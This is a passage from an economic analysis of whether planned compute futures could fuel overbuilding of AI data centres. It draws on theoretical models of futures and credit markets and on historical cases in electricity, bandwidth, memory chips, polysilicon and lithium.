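The neocloud could avoid the shortfall by selling futures at $2.40 for all 36 months. When rents average $1.80, it gains 60 cents an hour on the futures and repays the loan in full, while the buyers of the futures lose $15,768 per chip. But a lender who knows that futures have fixed the income may accept a smaller margin of income over loan payments. If income has to be only 1.05 times the payment, the loan grows to about $37,680, so a hedge at the wrong price can finance even more building than the wrong price alone. The main limit on this is that someone has to risk their own money buying at $2.40.

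Much of the lending for AI data centres would depend less on the forward curve, because it relies on a large customer's promise to pay. In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) described a common arrangement in which investors and a hyperscaler set up a separate company to own the data centre. That company borrows, while the hyperscaler keeps a minority stake and commits to a long lease. The lenders care mostly about the hyperscaler's ability to pay. Judge adds that Nvidia has become a backstop for neoclouds, which helps those with little capital borrow on attractive terms. The forward curve would matter most for chips with no committed customer, and for the years after a lease ends or the customer can leave.

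### What lenders and builders could gain

Transformer notes that a forward price could make finance cheaper by helping lenders value future rent. If that cut the interest rate in the example from 1% to 0.8% a month, the monthly payment on the $32,970 loan would fall by about $37. This would save 5 cents for every hour the chip runs, so some more data centres would become worth building. The extra capacity would not be excessive if customers wanted the hours at that price.

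Futures could also warn lenders of a coming glut. If traders see many data centres being built, they might leave the first year of the curve at $2.40 but cut the next two years to $1.60. Under the same rules, the loan would shrink from $32,970 to about $23,790, even though today's rent had not changed. A lender who looked only at today's rent would keep lending until the new data centres opened. The warning depends on traders knowing what is under construction, and anyone able to inflate the settlement index could hide the coming glut.

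Finally, the loss may hurt the buyers of futures less than it would hurt the neocloud. At $15,768 per chip, the loss on 10,000 chips comes to about $158 million, which could bankrupt a small neocloud but which a large investment fund would survive. Frank Partnoy, the Berkeley law professor, told Transformer that the risk could also end up with the people who understand it least, such as retail investors.

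### Hedged producers can take more risk

These benefits depend on producers behaving much as before once they have hedged. Newbery (1987), in *When Do Futures Destabilize Spot Prices?*, models a good that cannot be stored and lets producers change how they produce it. In the model, producers who can use futures to pass their price risk to speculators switch to riskier ways of producing, which makes both supply and the spot price less steady.

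Reliable power costs a neocloud more than a contract that lets the utility cut off its data centre on hot days. A neocloud that is worried about rents may pay for reliability to avoid carrying two risks at once. If it has fixed its rents with futures, it may prefer the cheaper contract. If its neighbours do the same, a heatwave will shut down all their chips together and rents will jump.

This example also shows a limit to Newbery's argument, because futures fix the price of a set number of hours, whether or not the chips are running. If the neocloud has sold futures on 1,000 chips and the heatwave shuts down 200, a rise in the month's rent from $2.50 to $3.00 costs it $73,000 on hours it can't supply. Hedging therefore discourages risks that strike when rents are high. It encourages risks that come with low rents, such as building a data centre before finding customers for it, because a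 short position pays out when rents are low.

Kawai (1983), in *Spot and Futures Prices of Nonstorable Commodities Under Rational Expectations*, reaches a more favourable result. In the model, futures leave short-term price swings in a non-storable good unchanged, and they reduce long-term swings if a change in demand tends to last from one period to the next. Changes in demand for AI probably do persist in this way. But Kawai assumes rational expectations, which is a strong assumption for a new market in the middle of a boom.

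Chari and Jagannathan (1990), in *The Simple Analytics of Commodity Futures Markets*, also study a good that nobody can store. Producers in their model commit to an output one period ahead, when they can see lasting changes in demand but not temporary ones. Without futures, a cautious producer responds weakly to a lasting rise in demand, because a temporary drop could still sharply lower the price. Futures let the producer respond fully, which makes prices steadier, though only under assumptions that Chari and Jagannathan call fairly stringent.

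For compute, the effect of futures on building matters more than their effect on prices, and futures can make building less steady even while they steady the price. Suppose the price and output of chip time are both normally 5, each extra unit of output lowers the price by 1, and lasting good news raises what buyers will pay by 2. If unhedged producers add half a unit of output for each expected price increase of 1, output rises by 0.67 and the price by 1.33. If hedged producers add a full unit instead, output and the price both rise by 1.

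That is a good trade if the news is true. If the extra demand never appears, the hedged producers have overbuilt by 1 unit instead of 0.67, and the price drops to 4.00 instead of 4.33. Chari and Jagannathan argue more generally that steadier prices do not necessarily leave people better off.

### Bets that compete with loans

A market for bets can also change how much money is available to lend. Che and Sethi, in *Credit Market Speculation and the Cost of Capital* (2014), examine this with credit default swaps, which insure against default and helped bring down prices in Fostel and Geanakoplos's model. In Che and Sethi's model, a borrower sells bonds to investors who disagree about its future income.

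In a simple example, a bond promises $100, costs $80 and will pay at least $40. An optimist with $80 can either buy one bond or sell insurance on two. Insuring a bond brings in $20 and could require a payout of $60. The seller has to set aside the full $60 as collateral, but the buyer's $20 counts towards it, so the seller needs only $40 of their own money per bond.

If only bondholders may buy the insurance, two other investors must be holding two bonds. The insurance has persuaded these nervous investors to lend, and the borrower receives $160. But if anyone may buy it, the buyers could be two pessimists who own no bonds and expect a default. The optimist's $80 then sits in a collateral account, and the borrower gets none of it.

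In practice, there are both kinds of buyer, and the net effect depends on how bad investors think the worst case could be. If they believe the bond will pay at least $70, insuring it takes only $30 of collateral, so bets tie up little money and the borrower gains overall. If the worst case looks bad, bets tie up a lot of money and the borrower pays more. Swaps like these could therefore amplify the cycle fairly directly, by making borrowing cheaper in a boom and more expensive in a crisis. However, Che and Sethi also find that unrestricted swaps can make borrowing costs steadier when investors' mood changes without affecting their view of the worst case.

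They find a further danger for borrowers who must replace old loans with new ones. If investors fear that nobody will refinance a borrower, they charge more interest. The debt grows and refinancing becomes harder, so their fear comes true. When anyone can buy swaps, this can happen to borrowers who would otherwise have been safe.

Research on company debt gives the theory some support. Che and Sethi cite a 2009 study in which Adam Ashcraft and João Santos found that the average company's borrowing became no cheaper once swaps on its debt began trading, while risky and opaque companies paid more. Ashcraft and Santos explained this differently, saying that lenders monitor a borrower less carefully once they have passed on the risk. Ilhyock Shim and Haibin Zhu found that Asian companies with swaps on their debt borrowed more cheaply in normal times, but the effect reversed after Lehman Brothers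 failed in 2008.

Other models have conflicting implications for whether to restrict the bets. In *The Impact of CDS on Firm Financing and Investment* (Darst and Refayet, 2014), allowing only bondholders to buy swaps lowers borrowing costs and raises investment, but also makes default more likely when business goes badly. Allowing everyone to buy them raises borrowing costs. Oehmke and Zawadowski (2013) point out that people who can buy swaps sell fewer bonds short, and that some traders buy bonds and swaps together. Banning swaps for people who don't own bonds could therefore raise borrowing costs.

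The comparison is loose, because compute futures pay out when rents move, not when a neocloud defaults. But an investor keen on AI could lend to a neocloud or buy H100 futures instead. If a neocloud sells the futures, its income becomes safer and other lenders may take the investor's place, whereas if the seller is a hedge fund, the investor's money only backs a bet. With a hypothetical deposit of $300 per contract, covering one chip for three years would tie up $10,800, about a third of the loan in the earlier example. The market would therefore have to be very large to divert much money from data centres.

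### Forward sales by a few large suppliers

Some producers may sell forward even when they have no risk to hedge. *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) models two producers of the same good that sell part of their output in advance and then decide how much to produce in total. Each produces more because of its forward sales.

As in the earlier example of a neocloud switching off chips, a lower price costs the producer nothing on units it has already sold. Miller and Podwol (2017), in *Forward Contracts, Market Structure, and the Welfare Effects of Mergers*, write this as a condition for the most profitable output. If each extra unit lowers the price by 1, the producer expands until

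price − (own output − own forward sales) = cost of one more unit.

The table applies this to two producers with a cost of 1 per unit, when buyers pay 10 minus total output.

| Who sells forward | Total output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.00 | 4.00 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Only A | 6.75 | 3.25 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Both | 7.20 | 2.80 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

When producer A sells forward, it shows its rival B that it will produce a lot, so B cuts back and A gains. B has the same incentive to sell forward. When both do, they earn less than if neither had, and their customers buy more at a lower price. Allaz and Vila show that the price approaches the cost of production as rounds of forward trading are added.

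Miller and Podwol extend the model to any number of producers. In their simulations, customers gain most with about three producers, and the effect disappears with one producer or very many. They also find that a forward market can make it easier for a few producers to collude.

Allaz and Vila's result may not carry over to compute, because their producers can make as much as they like. Two producers that have each built capacity for 3 units can't each make 3.6, however much they have sold in advance, and if they foresee the price war they may choose to build less. *On the Impact of Forward Markets on Investments in Oligopolistic Markets* (Murphy and Smeers, 2010) models producers that choose their capacity first. It finds that a forward market doesn't weaken their power over prices if they know what demand will be, but can weaken or strengthen it if they don't. *Capacity precommitment, price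 competition and forward markets* (2014) likewise finds that the benefit to competition disappears when producers build first and then compete on price.

This line of research gives little reason to expect futures to cause a chip glut. When on-demand chips have sold out, owners have no spare capacity to bring into use.

### Overbuilding without futures

AI companies may build too much for reasons unrelated to futures. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A company that invests more improves its own chances but worsens everyone else's, and it ignores the second effect.

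A textbook contest shows how wasteful this can be. Four companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each does best by spending $18.75 billion, so together they spend $75 billion to decide who gets a prize that would have existed anyway. If they had all spent half as much, each would still have had a one-in-four chance.

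Rungcharoenkitkul's paper compares investment in its model with the level that would be best for society. It sets the model's numbers using company accounts and published deals, and finds that investment exceeds that level by around 50%. If customers buy little extra when AI gets cheaper, investment reaches about three times that level. The results depend on the assumption that a few companies will dominate. If many can share the market, companies have less reason to race.

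The paper also finds that bigger booms lead to deeper busts, partly because of fire sales. AI chips have few other uses, so a company that must sell them in a bust will mostly find buyers in the same industry, who are also short of money. The more debt the company has, the larger its losses. Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, describes how these losses could spread. One default puts a batch of old chips on the market, which lowers their resale price and reduces the value of the chips that secure other loans.

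All of this could happen without a futures market. Futures might make the race a little worse by helping companies borrow to get ahead, since in the model early commitments financed with debt make a bust more likely. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, warns that shortages may add to overinvestment because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity. Futures might ease this pressure, because an AI developer that fears high rents could buy them instead of signing such a contract, and nobody would have to build a data centre for it. But cash-settled futures don't guarantee access to chips, which is probably what a developer worries about most in a race.

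During 2026, BIS publications gave stronger warnings about AI debt. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described the risks to financial stability as moderate. By June, *Progress and peril* was warning that lenders might withdraw suddenly if returns disappointed, and cause a protracted bust. It also described circular deals, in which a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI lab or neocloud that then commits to buying its chips or computing power. Companies disclose so little about these deals that a borrower might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

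PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle added about $350 billion of debt in five years, doubling what they owed. Rama Cont, the Oxford professor who sees debt rather than futures as the main danger, told Transformer that companies have borrowed to meet demand they predict by extrapolating the current trend. Cont thinks a crash might start with a model that needs far less computing power, as DeepSeek's seemed to in January 2025, or with software that puts idle chips to use.

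Cont is probably right about which danger is larger, because companies have already borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars and CME's contracts have not started trading. But the two dangers overlap if lenders start using the forward curve to decide how much to lend. The curve could then reinforce the extrapolation that worries Cont or provide the first evidence against it.

### American power plants, 1998–2003

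American power plants are a useful test because developers borrowed heavily to build them when traders were already buying and selling electricity for future delivery. Reforms in the 1990s opened the grid to merchant plants, which sell electricity at market prices without a regulator's promise that customers will cover their costs. In June 1998 the wholesale price in the Midwest briefly reached $7,500 per megawatt-hour, compared with a normal price of a few tens of dollars. Prices in California soared two years later.

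Developers responded by ordering huge numbers of gas turbines. Wholesale prices collapsed in mid-2001, but plants were already under construction, and the industry's capacity additions peaked at about 58 gigawatts in 2002. NRG Energy and Mirant, two of the largest merchant developers, went bankrupt in 2003, Calpine followed in 2005, and banks ended up owning power plants.

Forward sales supported some of this lending. Under a tolling agreement, an energy trading company paid a power plant a fixed fee for the right to have the company's gas turned into electricity there. Banks could lend against the fee almost as if it were rent. The trading companies offered these agreements partly because they expected to sell the electricity forward at a profit. The agreements moved risk from the plants to trading companies that could not bear it. After Enron failed in December 2001, its rivals lost their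 credit ratings and much of their business, and some of their promises to power plants became doubtful.

Forward prices probably had a smaller role. Active trading in electricity extended only a few years ahead, whereas a plant runs for decades, so lenders relied on consultants to forecast prices for most of its life. NYMEX, where CME now plans to list compute futures, introduced electricity futures in 1996, but few people traded them and it had withdrawn them by 2002. A consultant's mistaken forecast can cause as much overbuilding as a mistaken forward curve, and no trader can profit by correcting it.

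Several other things encouraged the boom. New turbines were much more efficient than old ones, gas was cheap in the late 1990s, and investors rewarded developers for growing quickly. Rising gas prices then contributed to the bust. A plant that burns 7 units of gas per megawatt-hour earns $27.50 after fuel costs when gas is $2.50 a unit and electricity sells for $45. If gas doubles to $5 and electricity rises only to $50, the plant earns $15. A developer that had sold its electricity forward without buying its gas forward would have done even worse.

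The overbuilding of power plants is hard to blame on a lack of information, because anyone could look up permit applications and construction starts. AI companies keep their building plans more secret, so traders in compute futures may recognise a coming glut later than electricity traders could have. The electricity industry has also overbuilt without forward markets. In the 1970s, regulated utilities planned for demand to keep growing by about 7% a year. Growth slowed sharply, and they eventually cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors.

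Forward contracts most likely made the merchant boom somewhat larger by helping developers with little money of their own to borrow, but price spikes and easy credit would probably have produced a boom without them. Because a gas plant can run for 30 years or more, a bank that seized one could wait for demand to catch up. Lenders against chips will lack that advantage, since they would have to sell or rent out a seized three-year-old chip at once, at whatever price they could get.

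## What forward and futures markets did in bandwidth, memory chips, polysilicon and lithium

Forward and derivatives markets have often failed to emerge in technology. When compute futures came up at an advisory committee meeting in August 2026, CFTC chair Michael Selig appealed to history, saying that "well-functioning spot, forward, and derivatives markets emerge" along with demand for scarce goods, according to Kutler. But a forward market in telecom bandwidth lasted about two years, and exchanges have tried since 1989 to establish futures on memory chips. Polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels, and lithium carbonate, a battery ingredient, do have busy futures markets, on the Guangzhou Futures Exchange in southern China. All four industries have had severe gluts.

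| Market | What people traded | When it began | Volume | Probable effect on building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Forward contracts for capacity on fixed routes | December 1999, late in the building boom | 321 Enron trades in 2000 | Negligible |
| Memory chips | Long-term supply deals, but no lasting futures market | Prepaid deals by 1989 | Private | Paid for some factories |
| Polysilicon, 2000s | Long supply deals with advance payments | In the shortage before the 2008 price peak | Private | Large |
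| Polysilicon, 2020s | Guangzhou futures | December 2024, two years after the price peak | 905,000 tonnes on the first day | May have delayed closures |
| Lithium carbonate | Guangzhou futures | July 2023, eight months after the price peak | Over 900,000 tonnes of open contracts in August 2025 | Unclear |

### Bandwidth, 1999–2002

Enron, the Texas energy company, opened its bandwidth business in December 1999. Ginty (1999) reported in *Enron Opens Bandwidth Commodity Trading Service* that the first contract was for a line between New York and Los Angeles. It was a forward contract, a private agreement to supply something later at a price fixed now. Like compute, bandwidth could not be stored, and old capacity lost value as equipment improved. To make one carrier's capacity interchangeable with another's, Enron set up "pooling points" where it could switch traffic between networks. It eventually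 had 25 of them and 18,000 miles of fibre, according to eWeek's *Enron Ends Broadbands Stand-Alone Role*.

In early 2000, Merrill Lynch analysts estimated that Enron could take in $13 billion a year from bandwidth trading. eWeek's *Wall St. Trades Bandwidth* compares this with the second quarter of 2001, when Enron's broadband unit lost $102 million on revenue of $16 million. At that rate, a year's revenue would have been about 0.5% of the forecast. eWeek's *Bandwidth Traders Gleeful Amid Gloom* reports that Enron made 321 bandwidth trades in all of 2000. The number reached 765 in the second quarter of 2001 and fell to 405 in the third, according to *Enron considers offer for bandwidth business*. After Enron went bankrupt, a bidder offered $10 million to $50 million for a unit once valued at $1.2 billion.

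Trading on this scale can't have caused the fibre glut. American phone companies were spending more than $100 billion a year on their networks by 2000, and the companies building the big new fibre networks had planned them well before Enron's first contract. Many of these companies relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by 8. New equipment was also letting each fibre carry far more data.

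If anything, the glut killed the market. Richard Elliott of Band-X, which ran a different kind of bandwidth marketplace, told Groom that carriers had little reason to create a standard contract until the excess capacity had cleared and prices had recovered. Channel Futures' *Trading Desk* also notes that prices had only fallen for a long time, and a buyer who expects prices to keep falling doesn't want to lock in a price. Compute buyers have more reason to do so, because chip rents have risen as well as fallen.

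Enron may have had an indirect effect by making fibre look like a better investment. Its shares rose by about a quarter on the day it presented its broadband plans to analysts in January 2000. By June, Williams, Dynegy and other energy companies were also looking into bandwidth trading (Thomas 2000, *Energy firms begin to embrace bandwidth trading*). But technology shares had peaked in March, so companies had little time to use investors' enthusiasm to raise money for new cables.

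Capacity swaps, which were separate from Enron's standard contracts, did more damage in the same period. Carriers often sold one another an "indefeasible right of use", the right to use a particular fibre, or a set amount of capacity, for a long fixed period. Suppose two carriers sell each other a 20-year right for $100 million. The payments cancel out and neither carrier gains a customer. Yet each books $100 million of revenue at once and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Ignoring the cost of the capacity they gave up, both look $95 million more profitable in the first year.

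According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, senior managers at the carrier Qwest knew by mid-1999 that revenue from its services would not sustain the growth it had projected. Qwest sold capacity rights to fill the gap, then turned to swaps when demand for those rights fell. In 2002 it withdrew about $950 million of swap revenue (The Register, 2002). A US House committee found evidence that Global Crossing, another carrier, had also used swaps to hide slowing growth.

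False revenue can keep a share price high, which makes it cheaper to raise money for building. The swaps may therefore have prolonged the boom, although most of the fibre was already in the ground or on order. A reliable public price would have helped auditors question the value carriers put on their capacity. A good index of chip rental prices could help in the same way with the circular deals between chip makers, AI labs and neoclouds that worry the BIS.

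### Memory chips

The memory industry has had sharp price swings without a futures market. Makers of DRAM chips suffered a glut in 1985 and 1986 and could not meet demand in 1988. *Computer Chips Could Become a New Commodity on Futures Markets*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times article, describes a California distributor who bought 5,000 chips for $3.50 each on a Wednesday and sold them for $5 each two days later. Stockbrokers and accountants who knew nothing about chips were trying to buy as many as a million.

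Apple bought too many memory chips because it feared running out. When the price fell, it had to build computers with the expensive chips while its competitors bought cheaper ones, and its earnings dropped. If Apple had been able to sell DRAM futures against its stockpile, the gain on the futures would have offset much of the loss.

Fear of running out also leads buyers to order more than they need. Suppose ten computer makers need 100 chips each and suppliers have only 900, which they share out in proportion to orders. If each company orders 100, each gets 90. A company that orders 112 while the others order 100 gets almost 100. But if all ten order 150, each still gets 90, and the shortfall looks like 600 chips when it is really 100. Suppliers who build factories to fill those orders end up with a glut, because buyers cancel the extra orders once chips are plentiful. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan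 and Seungjin Whang analysed this rationing game in 1997.

Cash-settled futures would do little to stop such double ordering, because they pay out money rather than chips. Texas Instruments found a better solution in 1989, when it persuaded some of its largest customers to pay in advance. It used the money to build factories and guaranteed those customers chips in return. Customers are less likely to inflate an order when they must pay up front.

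Two American exchanges planned to open DRAM futures in early 1990. Texas Instruments, Hitachi America and Hewlett-Packard said they would not take part. Philip McBride Johnson, a former CFTC chairman who was advising one of the exchanges, warned that futures fail "unless they become commonplace tools in the industry".

The next attempts were in Asia. The Singapore Exchange announced that it would launch DRAM futures in the first quarter of 2003, saying that chip makers and users needed to manage their risks (Mondo Visione, *Singapore Exchange To Launch World's First DRAM Futures In First Quarter 2003*, 2002). It later moved the launch to the second quarter and reduced the contract size from 10,000 chips to 1,000 (Mondo Visione, *SGX to launch DRAM futures in 2Q of this year*, 2003). Ben (2003) reported in *TFE to launch DRAM futures next year* that Taiwan's futures exchange had a similar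 plan for 2004.

None of these plans led to a lasting market. Agentic Sciences' *On-Chain Memory Price Index* (2026), a promotional page for such an index, says that no exchange-traded DRAM futures existed in May 2026. One obstacle is that each generation of chips soon replaces the last, so a contract has to keep changing. Another is that three companies now make most of the world's DRAM. Speculators have good reason to avoid betting against companies that know their own production plans and are large enough to move the price. The same problem could arise with compute futures if the hyperscalers traded them.

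Agentic Sciences also reports that DRAM contract prices rose by 58% to 63% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. This shortage, like the one in 1988, shows that slow factory building and nervous customers are enough to cause a large price swing, but not whether futures would have made the swing smaller. Speculators did have other ways to bet on memory. In April, the crypto exchange Pionex (2026) listed a perpetual future on a fund that holds memory makers' shares, and allowed positions of up to 20 times a trader's deposit.

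### The polysilicon contracts of the 2000s

Of these markets, polysilicon before 2008 provides the strongest case that forward contracts helped cause overbuilding. Solar-panel makers ran short of the material in the mid-2000s, and its spot price climbed from about $30 a kilogram in 2003 to more than $400 in 2008. To secure supplies, panel makers signed long-term contracts, some lasting ten years or more, usually with large advance payments. Producers used this money, and the promise of more, to build plants. World output more than tripled between 2008 and 2011. By the end of 2009 the spot price had fallen to about $60, partly because of the financial crisis and a cut in Spain's solar subsidies.

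The buyers were now worse off than rivals who had not signed contracts. Suppose a panel maker had agreed to buy 1,000 tonnes a year for ten years at $100 a kilogram, and had paid $100 million of the $1 billion total in advance. If the market price then fell to $60 and stayed there, the contract would cost $400 million more than buying on the spot market. The panel maker could save $300 million by breaking the contract and forfeiting its deposit, provided the producer didn't sue.

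Many buyers renegotiated or stopped buying, and some producers sued. In 2016 the American producer Hemlock won a judgment of almost $800 million against a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year. With exchange-traded futures, buyers would have had to pay their losses in margin as the price fell. Producers would have been more likely to get their money, but some panel makers would have run out of cash much sooner.

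The nearest equivalent in AI is the multi-year contract between a neocloud and an AI lab, which already supports a lot of borrowing. If rents halved, a lab would have the same reason to escape its contract that the panel makers had. This kind of overbuilding can happen without futures, and a lender relying on a long contract has to consider whether the customer could still afford it once cheaper capacity is widely available.

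### Polysilicon futures in Guangzhou

China's next polysilicon boom also came before polysilicon futures existed. The price rose above 300,000 yuan a tonne in 2022, producers built far too many plants, and by mid-2024 the price was about 40,000 yuan. The Guangzhou exchange opened polysilicon futures that December. People in the market told Argus that the futures were meant to ease the surplus. First-day trading came to about 905,000 tonnes, roughly half of China's annual output.

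*Leading Polysilicon Enterprise Officially Announces Production Cut Plan* (2024), from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), mentions a hope that futures would absorb surplus polysilicon. As with oil, this would happen through the carry trade, in which traders buy and store the commodity while selling futures against it. Their buying supports the price today, but it can also keep plants open that would otherwise close.

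After a meeting of China's leaders on 1 July 2025, traders expected the government to force factories to close. SMM's *Soaring to the daily limit! Polysilicon futures hit the first daily limit* (2025) links this news to the next day's 7% rise in polysilicon futures, the most the exchange then allowed in a day. *Polysilicon, Coking Coal Prices Surge in China on Supply-Side Reform Hopes* (Qi, 2025) reports that by 23 July the price had reached a record 50,080 yuan, up 53% since the start of the month.

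On 8 July futures again hit the 7% limit, and SMM's *Two limit up moves in five days* reports that the spot index rose 8.7% the same day. This doesn't prove that futures pulled spot prices up, because the government's plans could have moved both. The two rises also can't be compared properly, because futures might have risen further without the limit.

Inventories look more like evidence of speculation. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) puts stocks at 367,000 tonnes at the end of June, enough for more than three months. Few buyers accepted the new prices, but producers still raised output by 5.7% in July and were expected to add another 16% in August. In a real shortage, stocks should have been low or falling. However, anyone who expected the government to close plants had a sensible reason to store silicon.

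The rally may have prolonged the glut. Under a proposal in late July, 11 companies would jointly buy about 700,000 tonnes of excess capacity. Caixin reports that the effort stalled because higher prices had eased the pressure on struggling producers, making them reluctant to sell. Bernreuter Research's *News on 2025* (2025) reports that Daqo, a large producer, was back in profit by the third quarter. If so, speculation amplified the bust in an unusual way, by slowing the closure of plants. However, the government's campaign against price wars would probably have raised prices even without futures, so futures can explain only part of the delay.

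Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon capacity acquisition* accuses some futures investors of spreading rumours about capacity cuts to move the price. Its most direct evidence is that rumours of stockpiling faded in mid-September, soon after shareholders of solar companies had finished selling, but this provides little evidence of what futures traders did.

The exchange tried to restrain trading. SMM's *The Guangzhou Futures Exchange issued the Notice on Implementing Trading Limits* (2025) reports that from 21 July most clients could open no more than 10,000 lots a day in each contract. At three tonnes a lot, that still allowed 30,000 tonnes, and the price set its record two days after the limit began. The exchange was still adjusting its rules in 2026, when Mysteel's *The Guangzhou Futures Exchange adjusts minimum order size, trading fees* (2026) reported a minimum opening order of five lots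 and a fee of 0.025% from April. At 50,000 yuan a tonne, buying and selling again would cost 25 yuan a tonne in fees, which is trivial for anyone expecting a 7% move.

### Lithium carbonate

Lithium carbonate reached almost 600,000 yuan a tonne in November 2022, more than 11 times its price at the start of 2021. Yicai's *China's First Lithium Futures Dive as Trading Opens in Guangzhou* reports that it had fallen to as little as 176,500 yuan by April 2023, as new capacity opened. The Guangzhou futures began trading only that July, so they could not have contributed to the boom that funded this capacity.

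The first prices of China's lithium carbonate futures were a poor forecast. On the opening day, the January 2024 contract closed at 215,100 yuan, well below the spot price, because traders expected a surplus, according to Argus' *China's Li carbonate contracts close first day lower* (2023). In January, sellers delivered lithium at prices between 91,250 and 101,400 yuan, as Fastmarkets' *CME lithium hydroxide futures volumes accelerate amid first GFEX delivery period* reports. A refinery that had sold futures on the first day was well protected, but a lender who had used that day's price to estimate an unhedged refinery's income would have expected more than twice what the refinery earned. One bad forecast doesn't show that the futures curve is usually too high, but this error developed in less than six months, and CME's compute contracts are to run for 36 months.

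The crash led some producers to hedge. Zhu Qianghui, who manages a lithium refinery in Jiangxi, told Ge Yao (2026) of *China Securities Journal* that when prices were collapsing, the refinery could sell its stock only on long-term contracts or at a discount. It started using futures in early 2024 and now treats them as a normal part of its business. When the exchange's contract was approved, Liu (2023) wrote in *Lithium carbonate futures approved; to help hedge against price volatility* that hedging would encourage producers to expand, a doubtful benefit when a surplus was already on its way.

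Futures trading soon became very large relative to the supply of lithium. Caixin reports that open contracts in August 2025 covered more than 900,000 tonnes, which exceeded China's output for all of 2024. On 1 July 2026, traders exchanged contracts for 278,547 tonnes in a single contract month, about ten weeks of Chinese production, according to the broker's report *新能源及有色金属日报* (2026).

Commodity markets have seen such ratios before. Jacks notes that trading in American wheat futures overtook the annual crop in 1872 and reached nearly ten times the crop within a decade. Turnover can exceed the crop because a contract that changes hands ten times is counted ten times. The more serious risk was a shortage of lithium for delivery. In August 2025 the exchange had certificates for only about 23,600 tonnes in its warehouses. If holders of even 3% of the contracts had demanded delivery at once,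 the sellers would have had to find more. Traders had feared such a squeeze at the first delivery in January 2024, but it did not happen.

Lithium prices rose sharply from July 2025, helped by the same hopes of government action as in polysilicon. S&P Global's *China's lithium prices hit eight-month high as battery maker CATL suspends mine* (2025) reported that futures rose 8% on 11 August, to 81,000 yuan, after CATL suspended a mine. The exchange capped positions in the September contract at 3,000 lots and raised margins and fees. According to Caixin, these measures set off sharp reversals but did not end the speculation. Prices rallied again in November, and the exchange intervened again. Mysteel blamed the rally on sentiment and said it was squeezing battery makers' profits.

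The buyers in November may have been right. SMM's *The market structure of spot lithium carbonate tilts toward spot orders* reports that by January 2026 smelters held about five days' worth of finished lithium, down from more than 20 in the first half of 2025. The January futures had at times been as much as 20,000 yuan above the spot price, but the gap shrank to about 1,600 yuan in the delivery month, with spot lithium at 138,842 yuan. If speculators had been holding the price too high, stocks should have built up somewhere. Certificates in the exchange's warehouses did rise to 49,331 tonnes by July 2026, when the futures price was about 164,600 yuan, but the increase since August 2025 was only about a week's production.

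### Why comparisons before and after a launch mislead

Lithium also shows the main problem with judging futures by what happened after their launch. CME listed futures on lithium hydroxide, a closely related chemical, in May 2021. Fastmarkets notes that the spot price rose from between $10 and $20 a kilogram to $85 over about 18 months, then dropped back within a year. Someone might blame futures for the boom after studying only CME's launch, or for the crash after studying only Guangzhou's, but demand for electric cars and new mines explain both much better.

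Exchanges choose when to launch a contract, and they want one that people will trade. FIA's *Lithium futures trading surges* reports that CME watched the battery metals for almost a decade before listing futures on them. Customers usually ask for futures after prices have started to swing, as they did with DRAM in 1988 and have now done with compute.

Suppose a commodity's annual volatility is 20% in a calm year and 60% in a turbulent one, and each is equally likely every year. If exchanges list futures only after turbulent years, average volatility drops from 60% before a launch to 40% afterwards, even if futures have no effect. If turbulence tends to build over several years, as in the early part of a boom, futures will look harmful instead.

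Economists try to solve this by subtracting the change in a similar market that has no futures, a method called difference-in-differences. If the comparison market has also just had a turbulent year, its volatility will drop by the same 20 points on average, and the estimated effect of futures will correctly be zero. But if economists use an ordinary commodity whose volatility averages 40% in both periods, they will wrongly attribute the 20-point drop to futures.

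Bans help in studying the effects of futures because exchanges don't choose when they happen. *Strangling Speculation* (Wurm, 2021) examines Austria's ban on grain futures in Vienna in April 1903, which followed years of hostility towards speculators. Similar trading continued in Budapest. In the six months after the ban, the gap between each day's highest and lowest spot price widened in Vienna relative to Budapest for wheat, rye and oats. The gap narrowed slightly for maize, which had never had futures in Vienna. Day-to-day volatility also rose for rye and oats but fell for wheat, perhaps because Viennese dealers could still follow wheat futures in Budapest.

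This is good evidence that dealers became less sure of the right price on a given day, but weaker evidence about booms and busts, which take years. Many sellers also left Vienna after the ban, and the loss of trade alone could have widened the daily price range.

American steel offers a modern test because exchanges introduced futures for different products at different times. *Real Effects of Centralized Markets* (Martin, 2024) finds that prices for the same product became more uniform once it had futures. Producers hedged more, low-cost producers gained market share, and prices and profits fell. This supports Don Wilson's argument that large cloud companies benefit from opaque pricing, since they may have the most to lose from a public price. But sellers' prices can become more uniform and still rise and fall together, so Martin's result doesn't show whether futures stabilize an industry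 over time.

In *Does Index Futures Trading Reduce Volatility in the Chinese Stock Market?*, Chen, Han and colleagues used foreign stock markets to estimate how volatile Chinese shares would have been without index futures, and found that futures had reduced volatility. The method needs other markets that normally move with the one being studied, and chip rents have few of these compared with stocks.

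For lithium, *Research on the price discovery function of lithium carbonate futures market in China* finds that Guangzhou futures prices react to news faster than the spot price and help predict it. The study concludes that the futures promote stability. However, its data start on the day the futures began trading, so it cannot compare volatility before and after. A speculative jump could also appear in futures prices first and then spread to the spot price.

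A study of Chinese steel in the *Securities Market Herald* (2025) finds that futures made spot prices steadier for rebar, the steel bars in reinforced concrete, but more volatile for hot-rolled coil, a sheet steel used in many kinds of manufacturing. The study attributes this to rebar being fairly uniform with steadily growing demand, whereas coil came in many types and had less predictable demand, which made it harder to hedge. When demand surged, over-optimistic traders pushed futures prices up too fast, and spot prices followed.

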